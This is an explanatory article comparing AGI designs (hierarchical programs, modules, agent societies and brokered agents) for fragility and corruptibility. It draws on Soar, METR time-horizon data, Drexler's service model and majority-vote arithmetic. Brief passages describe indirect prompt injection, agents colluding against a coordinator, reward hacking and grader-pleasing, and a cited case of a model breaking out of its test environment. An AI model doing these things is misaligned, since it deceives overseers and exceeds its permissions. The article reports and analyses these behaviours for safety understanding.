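# Designs for artificial general intelligence: one hierarchical program, a set of modules, a society of agents, or agents under a central broker

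## The designs compared and the terms needed

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that can perform any task people routinely perform. Researchers disagree about how such a system would, or should, be organized. It could be a hierarchical program with a chain of command, a set of modules that each do one fixed job, a society of small agents that each pursue their own reward, or a society of such agents with a central broker that assigns work, resources and credit. The choice affects how the system breaks when a part fails and how easily someone can manipulate its decisions.

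Computer scientists were comparing such arrangements long before language models existed. Horling and Lesser (2005), in *A survey of multi-agent organizational paradigms*, treat the organization of a system as its roles, relationships and lines of authority, and report broad agreement that no single type of organization suits every situation. In AI safety research, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distributional AGI Safety* that most alignment methods assume one powerful system. They argue that general capability could instead appear first in a "patchwork" of less capable agents that pass each task to whichever of them has the right skill. Eric Drexler made a related case in an earlier Future of Humanity Institute report, describing general intelligence as a growing set of AI services that includes the service of developing new ones. Ngo (2020), in *AGIs as collectives*,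 compares a group of AGIs with a single AGI that contains several modules.

### One delivery problem, four designs

Suppose a wholesaler's computer system must forecast demand and plan the day's deliveries each morning, using at most 100 units of computing time. A rough forecast takes 20 units and a fine one 50. A quick delivery plan takes 40 and a thorough one 70. The fine forecast and the thorough plan together would take 120, so the system can refine either the forecast or the plan (for a total of 90) but not both. The designs differ in how they make that choice.

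A hierarchical program is a single system with one overall goal, in which higher levels set subgoals and lower levels carry them out. The goal here might be to minimize the combined cost of driving and missed orders. The top level estimates that a coming holiday will make demand hard to predict, so it assigns the lower levels a detailed forecast and a quick plan. Lower levels can report that a job is running late, but they don't bargain for more time because they gain nothing from it.

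A module is a part with a fixed job, a defined interface, and no goal beyond that job. In the modular version, one module produces a table of expected orders, another turns the table into routes, and a timer stops the run at 100 units. The engineers chose how many units each module gets, say 50 and 40, when they wrote the system. No part of the running system changes this split, so it is the same on a quiet Tuesday and on the eve of a holiday.

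An agent here is a part that chooses its actions to raise its own score, reward or wealth. An agent society is a system whose behaviour results from many agents interacting, with none in command. Marvin Minsky's *Society of Mind* is the best-known description of a mind made of many small parts. Suppose the forecaster earns money for accuracy and the planner for finding cheap routes, and each starts the day with 50 units. If the planner needs 20 more for a thorough plan, it can buy them from the forecaster by offering more than a detailed forecast would have earned. The forecaster then makes a rough forecast instead, so the price sets the split without anyone choosing it.

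A central broker is a single component that allocates work, resources or credit among agents and settles their conflicts. The forecaster and the planner still have separate scores, but now the forecaster asks the broker for 50 units and the planner asks for 70. The broker compares the requests and grants 50 to each, which is only enough for the planner to make a quick plan. If a van arrives late that afternoon, the broker also decides whose score drops. Today, a central broker is usually an orchestrator, a language model that splits a task and assigns the pieces to other models.

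### Goals and the final say

These designs differ in whether their parts have goals of their own and whether one part has the final say. People often treat these as one question.

| | One part has the final say | No part has the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Parts have no goals of their own | Hierarchical program | Modules |
| Parts have goals of their own | Agents under a central broker | Agent society |

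Part of the confusion comes from the word "agent", which current engineering papers use more loosely. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent, without reference to rewards, as a reasoning policy (typically a language model) with tools, a memory and a function that picks the next action. The paper distinguishes a single agent from four kinds of team: independent agents whose outputs go to an aggregator, agents under an orchestrator, agents that all talk to one another, and a hybrid of the last two. These categories describe who communicates with whom, so they help to place a system in a column of the table but not in a row. Even the column needs checking, because designers choose whether an orchestrator can override the models below it. The patchwork of Tomašev and colleagues also covers a wide range of designs, since its agents may cooperate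 closely, like the staff of an automated firm, or compete in a market, with or without an orchestrator.

The two questions are separable, because an experimenter can change who has the final say without changing the parts' goals. Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, built two teams of language models with the same five roles, worker prompts and tools, and had each team write a business report on each of 43 laptops. In one team the manager could only comment. In the other it could reject a worker's output and require a revision, at most twice per run. No worker had a score to protect or faced a penalty for ignoring the manager, so both teams belong in the top row of the table. A panel of five language models rated the reports slightly more useful when the manager could only comment (4.72 out of 5, against 4.62). The two teams' first drafts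 were statistically indistinguishable, which suggests that the forced revisions caused the loss. The comparison is not perfectly clean, because the binding manager also read the team's whole shared record, while the other read only the latest output. The effect is also small and was measured on only one kind of task, but it suggests that authority can affect a team's work even when no interests conflict.

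Designs also vary a good deal in how much authority they leave to their parts. *When Does Hierarchy Help? (2026)* compares four ways of coordinating a simulated factory on the same scheduling problem. The factory has three layers: the plant, its areas and their cells. Under the centralized protocol, a cell can in effect only accept the work it gets. When a job has to move, the plant reassigns it, and the area cannot repair the schedule locally. Under a different protocol, a cell in the same local situation may have different options. In the table, "the final say" means the authority to decide matters the parts cannot resolve.

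### What a broker does, and how it differs from a controller

A broker may do up to five jobs. It can route work, for instance by sending a question about next week's orders to the forecaster. It can allocate resources, here the 100 units. It can assign credit, which means working out which parts deserve the reward or blame for a result of the whole system. If a van leaves half empty, for example, the forecast may have been too high or the route badly planned. It can settle conflicts, as when two agents need the same machine at six in the morning. It can also enforce rules by cutting off an agent that exceeds its allotment. In a system that learns, credit assignment may be the most important of these jobs, because the credit agents receive shapes how they behave later.

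Few brokers hold all five, and the older literature has separate names for narrower roles. Horling and Lesser use "broker" only for an intermediary that accepts task requests and divides them among its group, sometimes after breaking them into smaller tasks. In their survey, a mediator can also arbitrate conflicts, and an "embassy" agent can refuse requests to communicate with the group. In *Urban Air Mobility as a System of Systems (2025)*, brokers and matchmakers connect agents and then let them talk directly, while a mediator stays involved, balances the workload and resolves conflicts. The central broker in the delivery example is closer to that mediator than to a broker as either source defines it.

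A controller only gives orders. The top level of a hierarchical program is a controller, and in the simplest hierarchy that Horling and Lesser describe, which has two levels, the upper level completely specifies what the lower one does. A broker decides between rival claims from parties that each gain from winning. It often depends on those same parties for the facts, since the forecaster, for example, has the best information about how much accuracy it would lose with 20 units instead of 50. A controller can also receive bad information from below, but the parts that supply it gain nothing by distorting it.

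By this test, the binding manager in Agachan and colleagues' experiment was a controller. The same test applies to orchestrators. An orchestrator that divides a task among models with no separate interests routes and allocates work as a broker does, but it has hardly any rival claims to rule on. It would have such claims if it managed agents from several vendors, each earning a fee per task.

### Fragility and corruptibility

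Fragility is how much an accidental fault in one part damages the whole system. Corruptibility is how easily a system's parts, outsiders, or the decider's own goals can divert its decisions from their stated purpose. A system can have either weakness without the other.

Suppose the wholesaler runs a hierarchical program on a single machine, with a fixed rule that splits the budget by the calendar alone. The system is barely corruptible, because no report can change the split, but it is fragile, because no van leaves if the machine fails at five in the morning. Now suppose the wholesaler uses a broker with two standby copies on other machines, so that a hardware fault delays work by only a few seconds. The forecaster has learned that it gets 50 units when it reports unusual uncertainty, so it does so every day. All three copies would grant the units because they receive the same false report,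 so the spare copies protect only against breakdown.

Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, their review of attacks on AI agents. Redundancy and cross-checking may help against independent errors, but agents that collude (act together against the purpose of the system that contains them) can exploit the coordination mechanism itself. Breakdowns and attacks are easy to confuse because they often involve the same component. Horling and Lesser warn that if the agent at the top of a hierarchy fails, the structure may lose its cohesion, and that restoring the information the agent held may take its replacement considerable effort. A backup copy addresses that breakdown, but it does not address Baek and colleagues' warning that whoever compromises an orchestrator can influence many of the agents below it.

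Kim and colleagues divide a team's failure rate by the failure rate of one model working alone, and get ratios of roughly 1.1 to 1.3. These ratios measure how often the whole task fails, so they are closer to fragility in the sense used here than the much larger numbers they also report, 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for agents under an orchestrator. The larger numbers estimate the extra computing work that coordination failures cause during a run.

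Corruption can reach a decider through three channels. It can come from the parts below, as when the forecaster exaggerates every day, or when a forecaster and a planner agree to inflate their claims. It can come from outsiders. A shopkeeper might use the comment field of an order form to tell the language model reading it to serve this shop first, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection. It can also come from the decider's own goals, without anyone deceiving it. A broker scored on how many vans leave on time can give the forecast too few resources to speed up the planning, even if half the vans then carry the wrong goods.

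All three have counterparts in the taxonomy of Baek and colleagues, which instead classifies threats by the component an attack affects, the boundary it crosses and the property it violates. As security researchers, they consider a system's own goals mainly where an attacker could implant or exploit them, whereas the delivery broker can go wrong without an attacker because its score was badly chosen.

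A broker is incorruptible if nothing can make its decisions depart from its stated rule through any of these channels. This standard is hard to meet, but it doesn't require the rule to be good. A broker that faithfully follows a foolish rule wastes the budget but isn't corrupt, and neither is one that makes an honest mistake.

### Three hard cases

A mixture-of-experts network is a neural network in which a small component, the router, sends each piece of input to a few of many sub-networks, the "experts". Training adjusts the router and the experts jointly to reduce one shared error. No expert has a score of its own or acts to attract more input, so the network is not a society of agents, although its router resembles a broker. It belongs in the top row of the table, on the border between the hierarchical program and the set of modules. The router chooses where each input goes but sets no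 subgoals, and the experts' specialities emerge in training, whereas an engineer defines a module's job. The router does one of the five jobs, and the training procedure assigns credit. If engineers instead rewarded each expert separately for the inputs it won, the network would start to become a set of agents under a broker.

Companies are hard to classify for a different reason. The organization chart resembles a hierarchical program, but employees have their own careers and wages to look after, and head office spends much of its time ruling on rival claims from departments. A typical company is therefore a case of agents under a central broker. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, compare a for-profit company with a system of language-model agents. In the company, management sets the goals, contracts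 do much to shape the incentives, and directors or trustees provide oversight, so even the broker answers to someone. In the agent system, the user or provider sets the goals, a reward function supplies the incentives, and the platform's creators provide oversight. The classification also depends on whether the company is viewed from inside or outside. Tomašev and colleagues note that a corporation can function as a single agent with aims distinct from those of its members, so one company may be a brokered system internally and an ordinary member of an agent society in its market. Some firms also mix designs internally. Horling and Lesser describe hierarchies whose divisions fully control their own products, while a higher body evaluates their performance and offers guidance but stays out of their decisions.

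In the third case, the most common in practice, many copies of one language model each have a different role. Such a system may not have many deciders at all. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow (2026)* gives conditions under which one model, taking the roles in turn within a single conversation, reproduces the behaviour of the whole team. The tools must have predictable effects for given inputs, the choice of who acts next must depend only on the visible history and the tools' outputs, and the model must either generate text deterministically or share its source of randomness with the team. Then the network receives the same input at every step in both setups, so by induction every possible transcript has the same probability in both. In the accompanying tests, on seven benchmarks and mostly with the older model GPT-4o-mini, a single agent could match such teams in performance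 at lower cost.

The result assumes that each role reads the same visible history, so it does not cover a forecaster and a planner that keep private information from each other. The tests also used cooperative tasks. The copies' place in the table depends on whether each has something of its own to gain. Copies are agents if training or instructions push them to compete with each other for computing time, even though they share every weight. Copies that merely carry the labels "forecaster" and "planner" are modules, or the lower levels of a hierarchical program if one of them commands the rest.

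Sharing those weights probably has both benefits and risks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that copies of one base model will be less misaligned with one another, which would leave a broker fewer conflicts to resolve. But copies can also share mistakes, and Baek and colleagues caution that when seemingly independent agents fail together, their agreement can look like a consensus.

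## One hierarchical program

Soar, under development since the early 1980s, is a detailed example of a hierarchical program that splits its goal into subgoals and passes the results back up. Laird, Newell and Rosenbloom (1987) presented it in *SOAR* as an architecture for general intelligence, a fixed set of mechanisms that would work for any task once given the relevant knowledge.

### How Soar splits a goal

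Soar's basic unit is the operator, which can be an internal step, such as adding two numbers, or an action in the world, such as driving a robot forward. As Laird explains in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), separate rules propose operators, evaluate them and apply them. All the rules for proposing and evaluating that match the current situation fire in parallel. When no more of them match, a fixed procedure compares the resulting preferences, such as "A is better than B" or "reject C", and picks one operator.

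The hierarchy appears when this procedure gets stuck, which Laird calls an impasse. This can happen because no rule proposes an operator, the preferences don't determine which operator is best, or no rule can carry out the chosen operator directly. Soar then opens a substate, a workspace for finding the missing knowledge, and runs the same cycle inside it. For example, a robot might select "move to the next room" without having a rule that does this directly. In the substate, it selects smaller operators, such as turning and driving forward. Those can also lead to impasses, so the hierarchy grows as deep as the task requires.

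The wholesaler's delivery system could work this way. The top state selects "prepare today's deliveries", and the substate below it proposes two ways to use the spare computing time, a fine forecast or a thorough plan. If no rule prefers one to the other, Soar opens another substate, which estimates what each would save and returns a preference for the forecast. That preference breaks the tie, and the level above resumes. Soar also learns from the episode through chunking, which *Flexibly Instructable Agents* describes as creating a new rule whenever a subgoal returns a result that resolves an impasse. On the eve of the next holiday, that rule could select the fine forecast immediately.

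The upper levels keep control while the lower ones work. Soar rechecks the selected operator after each wave of rules and drops it if the rule that proposed it no longer matches the situation. For example, if a wholesaler cancels the day's deliveries, lower-level work on those deliveries no longer has a purpose and stops.

Researchers have used Soar in robots, computer games and large simulations, and it is still available as free software. But people have to write much of its starting knowledge as rules, which is slow when the system is meant to handle any task. Large language models get most of their knowledge from training instead.

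### A program whose hierarchy nobody wrote

A single language model can also pursue a goal through subgoals. *From Prompt–Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (Alenezi, 2026) describes the usual loop. The model receives the goal and a record of the work so far, and proposes the next action or subgoal. Ordinary software checks the proposal against its policies, runs any tool the model called, and adds the result to the record. The loop repeats until the model gives an answer or the software stops it. Some developers add a separate planning step that writes out all the subtasks first, but often the plan emerges in the model's text.

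Such a system counts as one program because no part of it is scored separately. Training adjusts all the network's weights to improve one overall measure, and a single stream of output decides what happens next. The hierarchy is harder to see than in Soar, where an engineer can list the open substates. Some of it appears in the model's written plans, but the network also seems to do much of its step-by-step work without writing it down. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested one of OpenAI's models without letting it write out its reasoning. The model had about an even chance of completing tasks that take people roughly 15 to 40 minutes, but the test suite had few tasks hard enough for it, and the estimate is rough. It did much better than earlier models on tasks that need several dependent steps. This suggests that the network can chain steps internally, but not that it organizes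 them as goals and subgoals.

Training uses one measure of success, but the trained network may not have one consistent goal. People have to infer the network's top goal from its behaviour, whereas in Soar a programmer can write the top goal down.

### Why one goal is attractive

The main advantage of this design is that its parts have no incentive to bargain or distort their reports, so the top level can move computing time to wherever it helps most.

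Training also gives a single network an unusually direct method of credit assignment. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm, calculates how much the final error would change if each weight changed slightly. If L is the error and w is any one weight, training replaces w with

w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η is a small step size. Suppose one network both forecasts orders and plans routes, and a van leaves half empty. The calculation runs backwards from the cost of the wasted trip, through the weights that chose the route, to the weights that produced the forecast. Each weight changes according to its influence on the error, so the forecaster and the planner don't have to argue over who was to blame.

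This works best when the error responds smoothly to every weight and arrives soon after the decision. Long tasks often provide only a single score at the end, perhaps after hundreds of actions. Reinforcement learning can still make the actions that preceded a good score more likely, but one number gives little information about which of them contributed to it. Reinforcement learning also requires a way to score the result. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers, but is harder to apply to work such as choosing a research direction.

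### What single models do on long tasks

The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *METR's Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* times human experts on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and fits a curve to each model's success rate. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, using METR's data, lists time horizons for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, as about 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%.

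METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse on tasks that called for judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful.

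These figures need careful reading because METR's original tasks are self-contained and well specified, and software can score them. The human times are for skilled people new to the project, who may need far longer than people who know it. The estimates also depend on which tasks are in the set. When METR (2026) enlarged it in January, the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, while the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that plausible systematic errors in the human times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the rate of growth changed by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both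 are tenfold increases.

Results from ordinary work are lower. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI reports that its coding agents complete 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They complete 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so better models may not explain the whole rise. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that models reach 80% success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks at Epoch AI, a research organization, and none met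 its standard for an employee.

Single models can therefore carry out long pieces of work, but much less reliably when the work is messy. Even among METR's tidier tasks, those that models can complete with 80% reliability are much shorter than those they can complete with 50% reliability.

### How small errors add up

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. A simple formula shows why this could happen. Suppose a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and one failure ruins the result. The chance that the whole task succeeds is

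P = pⁿ.

With 100 independent steps that are each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 1,000 steps it is about 0.004%. A system has an even chance of completing roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, which is 69 steps at an error rate of 1% and 690 at 0.1%.

The formula is useful for showing how errors multiply, but it doesn't fit the measurements very well. If the number of steps grows in proportion to human time, the formula implies that a model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Claude Opus 4.6 it is closer to a tenth. The estimates are uncertain (Metavert gives a range of 5.3 to 60.6 hours for the 50% horizon), but METR reports another result that also conflicts with the formula. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon, failed every time on another third, and had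 mixed results on the rest. Independent errors would have produced mixed results on nearly all of them. Many failures therefore seem to come from something the model can't do rather than from chance errors.

### Simon's two watchmakers

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, describes a way to limit the damage from interruptions. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, build watches of about 1,000 parts each. Customers phone them often, and each time a watchmaker adds a part, there is a 1% chance of an interruption. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When he is interrupted, he loses only his work on the current subassembly.

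Simon calculates that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch, from three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small, 10 larger and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work on average and Hora about 5, a ratio of 20.
- Tempus finishes only about 44 of every million attempts (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰), while Hora finishes about nine in ten (0.99¹⁰), a ratio of about 20,000.

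Multiplying 1/111 by 20 and by 20,000 gives roughly 3,600, which Simon rounds to 4,000. This slightly overstates Hora's advantage, because it counts only five parts for each of his attempts, although most of them succeed and use all ten. Counting every part that each man can expect to place gives about 2.3 million for Tempus and 1,170 for Hora, a ratio nearer 2,000. When Simon applied the model to biological evolution, he warned against taking the number seriously, since the model's assumptions are unrealistic. Either ratio supports his conclusion that the time needed to build something complex depends heavily on whether there are stable stages along the way.

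The same idea applies to the chain of 100 steps. Suppose a program checks its work after every ten steps and repeats any block that contains an error. Each block succeeds about 90% of the time, so the program needs about 111 steps on average to finish correctly. If it checks only at the end and starts over after any error, it needs about 273. Programmers already work in blocks when they test and save each piece of code before writing the next.

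Simon's argument supports stable intermediate parts in all four designs, because he used "hierarchy" for any system made of subsystems that have subsystems of their own, whether or not one gives orders to another. It doesn't by itself support building a mind out of agents, since Hora's subassemblies have no goals of their own and Hora, like Tempus, is a single worker with a single plan. The argument also assumes that the watchmaker always notices when an assembly has fallen apart, whereas a program can keep running for hours after a mistake.

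### Brooks's objection to central planning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued in the 1980s that central planning was the wrong basis for a robot. In the usual approach, called sense-plan-act, a robot built a model of its surroundings, used the model to plan, and then carried out the plan. This was slow, and the plan could be out of date as soon as someone moved a chair. Each stage also depended on the one before it, so a failure in any of them could stop the robot.

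In 1986 Brooks published an alternative, the subsumption architecture, which divides a robot's control into layers of behaviour. The lowest layer might avoid obstacles, the next might make the robot wander, and a third might make it explore. All the layers read the sensors and run at the same time, and a higher layer takes control by blocking or replacing signals in a lower one. Engineers get each layer working before they add the next. If the exploring layer breaks down without sending false signals, the robot can still wander around without hitting anything. Each layer is something like one of Hora's subassemblies, because it still works when the layers above it don't.

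The approach produced robots that coped well with changing surroundings, including Genghis, which walked on six legs, and Herbert, which collected soda cans. It did less well on tasks that need memory, detailed maps or language, and it was hard to design the connections between layers so that the right behaviour took priority. Many later systems combined this approach with planning. Alenezi describes hybrids in which fast reactive layers handle immediate control while a slower planner sets goals, and notes that their reliability depends on clear interfaces, rules for passing problems upward, and time limits.

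Brooks's robots showed that intelligent-looking behaviour doesn't always require a central plan. But his layers had no scores or wealth of their own, so they were closer to modules than to agents. The hybrids suggest that his objection was much stronger against a planner that had to approve every movement than against planners in general.

### Can one system repair its own mistakes?

A defender of the single program can reply that the error formula leaves out repair. People often make mistakes on long projects, but they finish because they notice most of them. If a system fixes some share of its errors before they do damage, only the remaining errors count. The table starts from an error rate of 1% per step before repair and assumes that repairs use no extra resources and cause no new errors.

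| Share of errors repaired | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Recent results give this reply some support. METR describes a typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. A model that couldn't recover from mistakes would rarely finish such a task. If a 12-hour task took 500 actions, a model that never repaired its errors would have to keep its error rate to about 0.14% per action to succeed half the time. It seems more likely that models repair many of their errors than that they make so few.

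The evidence against this is that a program has to detect a mistake before it can repair it. GPT-5 failed some tasks on every run, and neither another attempt nor a vote among several copies would have solved them. Newer models are still inconsistent on work that looks routine. According to OpenAI, as reported in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of a test's questions about real spreadsheets and reports correctly on all five attempts, and missed the rest at least once.

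Models probably repair errors best when something outside them, such as a failed test, reveals the error. METR's results on judgment fit this explanation, since a model gets no immediate sign that its evaluation design is useless. But the explanation is incomplete. iXBT reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models, even though software can test code. The reply therefore weakens the argument from compounding errors but doesn't defeat it. A single program can be much more reliable than the formula alone suggests, but errors it can't recognize still spread to everything that depends on them.

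### No parts to bribe, but one goal to get wrong

A hierarchical program largely closes one of the three channels of corruption. Its parts have no rewards to protect, so nobody can bribe them and they have no reason to collude. If a faulty forecasting level passes a wrong forecast to the level above it, engineers can debug it like any other software fault. Outsiders can still corrupt the program, because a shopkeeper's hidden instruction can reach the same network that plans the whole day.

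The larger risk is a badly specified goal. Suppose the wholesaler tells the system to minimize driving costs and forgets to mention missed orders. The top level will favour short routes, and the lower levels will carry out that choice as well as they can, even if half the shops get nothing. More capable lower levels will pursue the wrong result more thoroughly. The design also has no separate forecaster, rewarded for accurate orders, to counter the top level's choice.

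Trained models can acquire a wrong goal less visibly, because training rewards whatever earns a high score. METR has to check its test runs for reward hacking, in which a model gets the score without doing the task as intended. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted. This is an impression rather than a measurement. A wrong goal would also prevent a system from repairing itself, because it would check its work against that goal and find nothing to fix.

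## A collection of modules without goals of their own

A hierarchical program needs the right goal at the top, whereas a modular design leaves the overall goal out of the running system. The goal stays with the people who chose each module's job and how the modules connect. Defenders of modular designs claim that a collection of services, each with a fixed job and limits on what it can see and do, could perform any task people routinely perform once interfaces connect them. In the modular delivery system, the shops get their orders because engineers connected a sensible forecaster to a sensible planner, even though no part of the system aims to keep the shops supplied.

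A collection of modules clearly works for a fixed list of tasks. A language model that calls a chess engine can play as well as the engine, though neither was trained to do what the other does. General intelligence is harder because people also take on tasks nobody planned for, and a fixed set of modules has no module for those.

### Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) deals with this problem by counting the development of new services as a service. Suppose the wholesaler starts selling fruit and needs to predict how fast it spoils. A development service could train a model on past sales, test it, and deliver it with a defined input and output. The system would gain a module without any change to the old ones. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with a general ability to develop capabilities. He also distinguishes learning from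 competence, since a finished service can be very good at its job without continuing to learn.

Drexler applies the same idea to AI research, which also consists of tasks that specialized tools can automate. Better tools speed up the research that produces them, so progress could accelerate without any system rewriting itself. He argues that any method that would let a single agent repeatedly improve its own design, as earlier accounts of an "intelligence explosion" imagined, would speed up ordinary research first. As development services covered more tasks, the range of services would approach everything people might want, a result he calls Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Some of the products might be agents, but progress wouldn't depend on them.

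People would still decide which services to build, with help from models trained to predict what humans approve of. Drexler presents CAIS partly as a description of how AI development already works and partly as a recommendation. The description fits less well now that one language model can translate, write code and plan routes. But he defines a service by what it does, so one network can provide many services.

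### Narrow roles for a general model

Drexler's later proposal takes up that possibility by giving general language models narrow roles. Suppose the wholesaler wants to choose sites for new depots:

1. One copy of the model proposes several plans.
2. Other copies, with different instructions or extra training, estimate the costs and look for faults.
3. People choose a plan, using explanations that the models prepare.
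4. Further copies help carry out a small part of it, perhaps a single depot.
5. People and models review the results and revise the plan before going further.

Each copy works in a separate episode. It starts from the same fixed network, receives only the inputs for its role, and keeps no memory afterwards. A ten-minute episode can produce a ten-year plan, so long-range planning doesn't require a planner that runs for years. Some jobs need stored information, and for those Drexler prefers records that people can read and audit.

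The design is meant to tolerate models that usually do roughly what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes. No single proposal or evaluation has much effect on the outcome, and an extra check uses computing time rather than paid staff time. But the modules are now limited mainly by the roles they are given, and the network that estimates costs may be able to do far more than that.

### The pressure to turn tools into agents

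The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that developers will not keep to such limits. He uses "tools" to mean systems that only compute and leave every action to people, and "agents" to mean systems trained by reinforcement learning to act on their own, whether or not they compete with other parts of a system.

Gwern expects agents to be both cheaper to use and more capable than tools. The economic argument is that a tool has to wait for someone to approve its plan, while an agent that dispatches vans directly can respond to a closed road in seconds. Agents can also become more capable by learning to choose what to look at and how to use their computing time. For example, a forecaster that can phone the shops it is unsure about will probably do better than one that has to work from a fixed table.

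*Tools want to become agents* adds that even a pure planning tool, if asked for the best plan, may recommend putting itself in charge if it counts itself among the available resources. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say that training also pushes AIs towards agency, because they become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. They say that laboratories want this because customers do. Their examples include OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

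Drexler doesn't deny that people will build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated". He replies that services can provide the same value with more opportunities for checking, and that competition gives companies little reason to hand over strategic decisions. The wholesaler can automate dispatching without letting the software decide whether to enter the fruit business. Another reply is that language models get most of their intelligence from predicting a fixed body of text, which involves no action. That reply has weakened as reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics.

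Gwern's economic prediction has held up well, since developers now sell systems that work for hours without approval. Such a system can still be one part of a modular design. A coding model might work alone for a day in a sealed copy of a project, then hand its changes to a separate test program. But larger jobs require more planning and improvising, so the label "module" becomes less useful for predicting how the system will behave.

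### Soares's dilemma

Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has argued to Drexler that dividing an AI system into services leads to a dilemma. Either the services fail to capture the heart of intelligence and so can't do the work that matters, or one of them contains enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem, the problem of getting a very capable system to do what people intend. Designing a new kind of engine, for example, may require a component that understands things no human yet understands, and calling that component a design service doesn't make it safe.

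Drexler answers that his model never assumed limited intelligence. He argues that a highly capable system need not pursue broad goals. A translation system, for example, can draw on extensive knowledge of the world and still only translate. He also argues that engineering design divides into distinct subtasks, none of which has to look like an agent. He concedes that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in a system of services need more study. In a variant of his approach, one component is very powerful, and software checks its designs against a formal specification. This may contain the component, but it does not address the harder problem of building a system that people could safely defer to forever.

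The disagreement depends largely on whether people and other modules can check the powerful component's work. The component's motives matter less if they can test its engine design thoroughly. But if the design relies on ideas no one else can evaluate, the component's narrow role gives little protection. Neither side has settled how often important work relies on such ideas.

### Three tries and a majority vote

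The benefits of modularity are easier to calculate for accidental mistakes, because a small part is cheap to run several times. The chain of 100 steps, each 99% reliable, had about a 37% chance of success. Now suppose three copies attempt every step independently and the system takes the majority answer. If each copy has an error rate e, and wrong answers always agree, the vote fails when two or three copies are wrong:

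3e²(1 − e) + e³.

With e at 1%, this is about 0.03%. The chance of completing all 100 steps rises to about 97%, and the amount of computation triples. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about 74% of the time with three tries per step and 99% with five.

Much of this gain disappears if the copies make the same mistakes. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) models this as an occasional shared failure that changes every worker's error rate at once. In the table, a shared failure makes all three copies wrong, and each copy's total error rate stays at about 1%.

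| Share of each copy's errors that all three make together | Error rate after voting | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 97% |
| One tenth | 0.12% | 88% |
| Half | 0.51% | 60% |
| All | 1% | 37% |

Adding copies to the vote barely helps when a tenth of the errors are shared, because even an unlimited number can't raise the success rate above about 90%.

Errors can also overlap less completely. Suppose each copy's error depends partly on a common factor and partly on its own noise, with a correlation of ρ between copies. According to a limit that *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives, the error rate of a very large committee deciding by majority approaches

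Φ(Φ⁻¹(e) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For an individual error rate of 1%, the limit is about 0.05% when ρ is 0.5 and about 0.5% when ρ is 0.8. So voting can still be useful with correlated errors, but it can't make the error rate as small as the designer likes.

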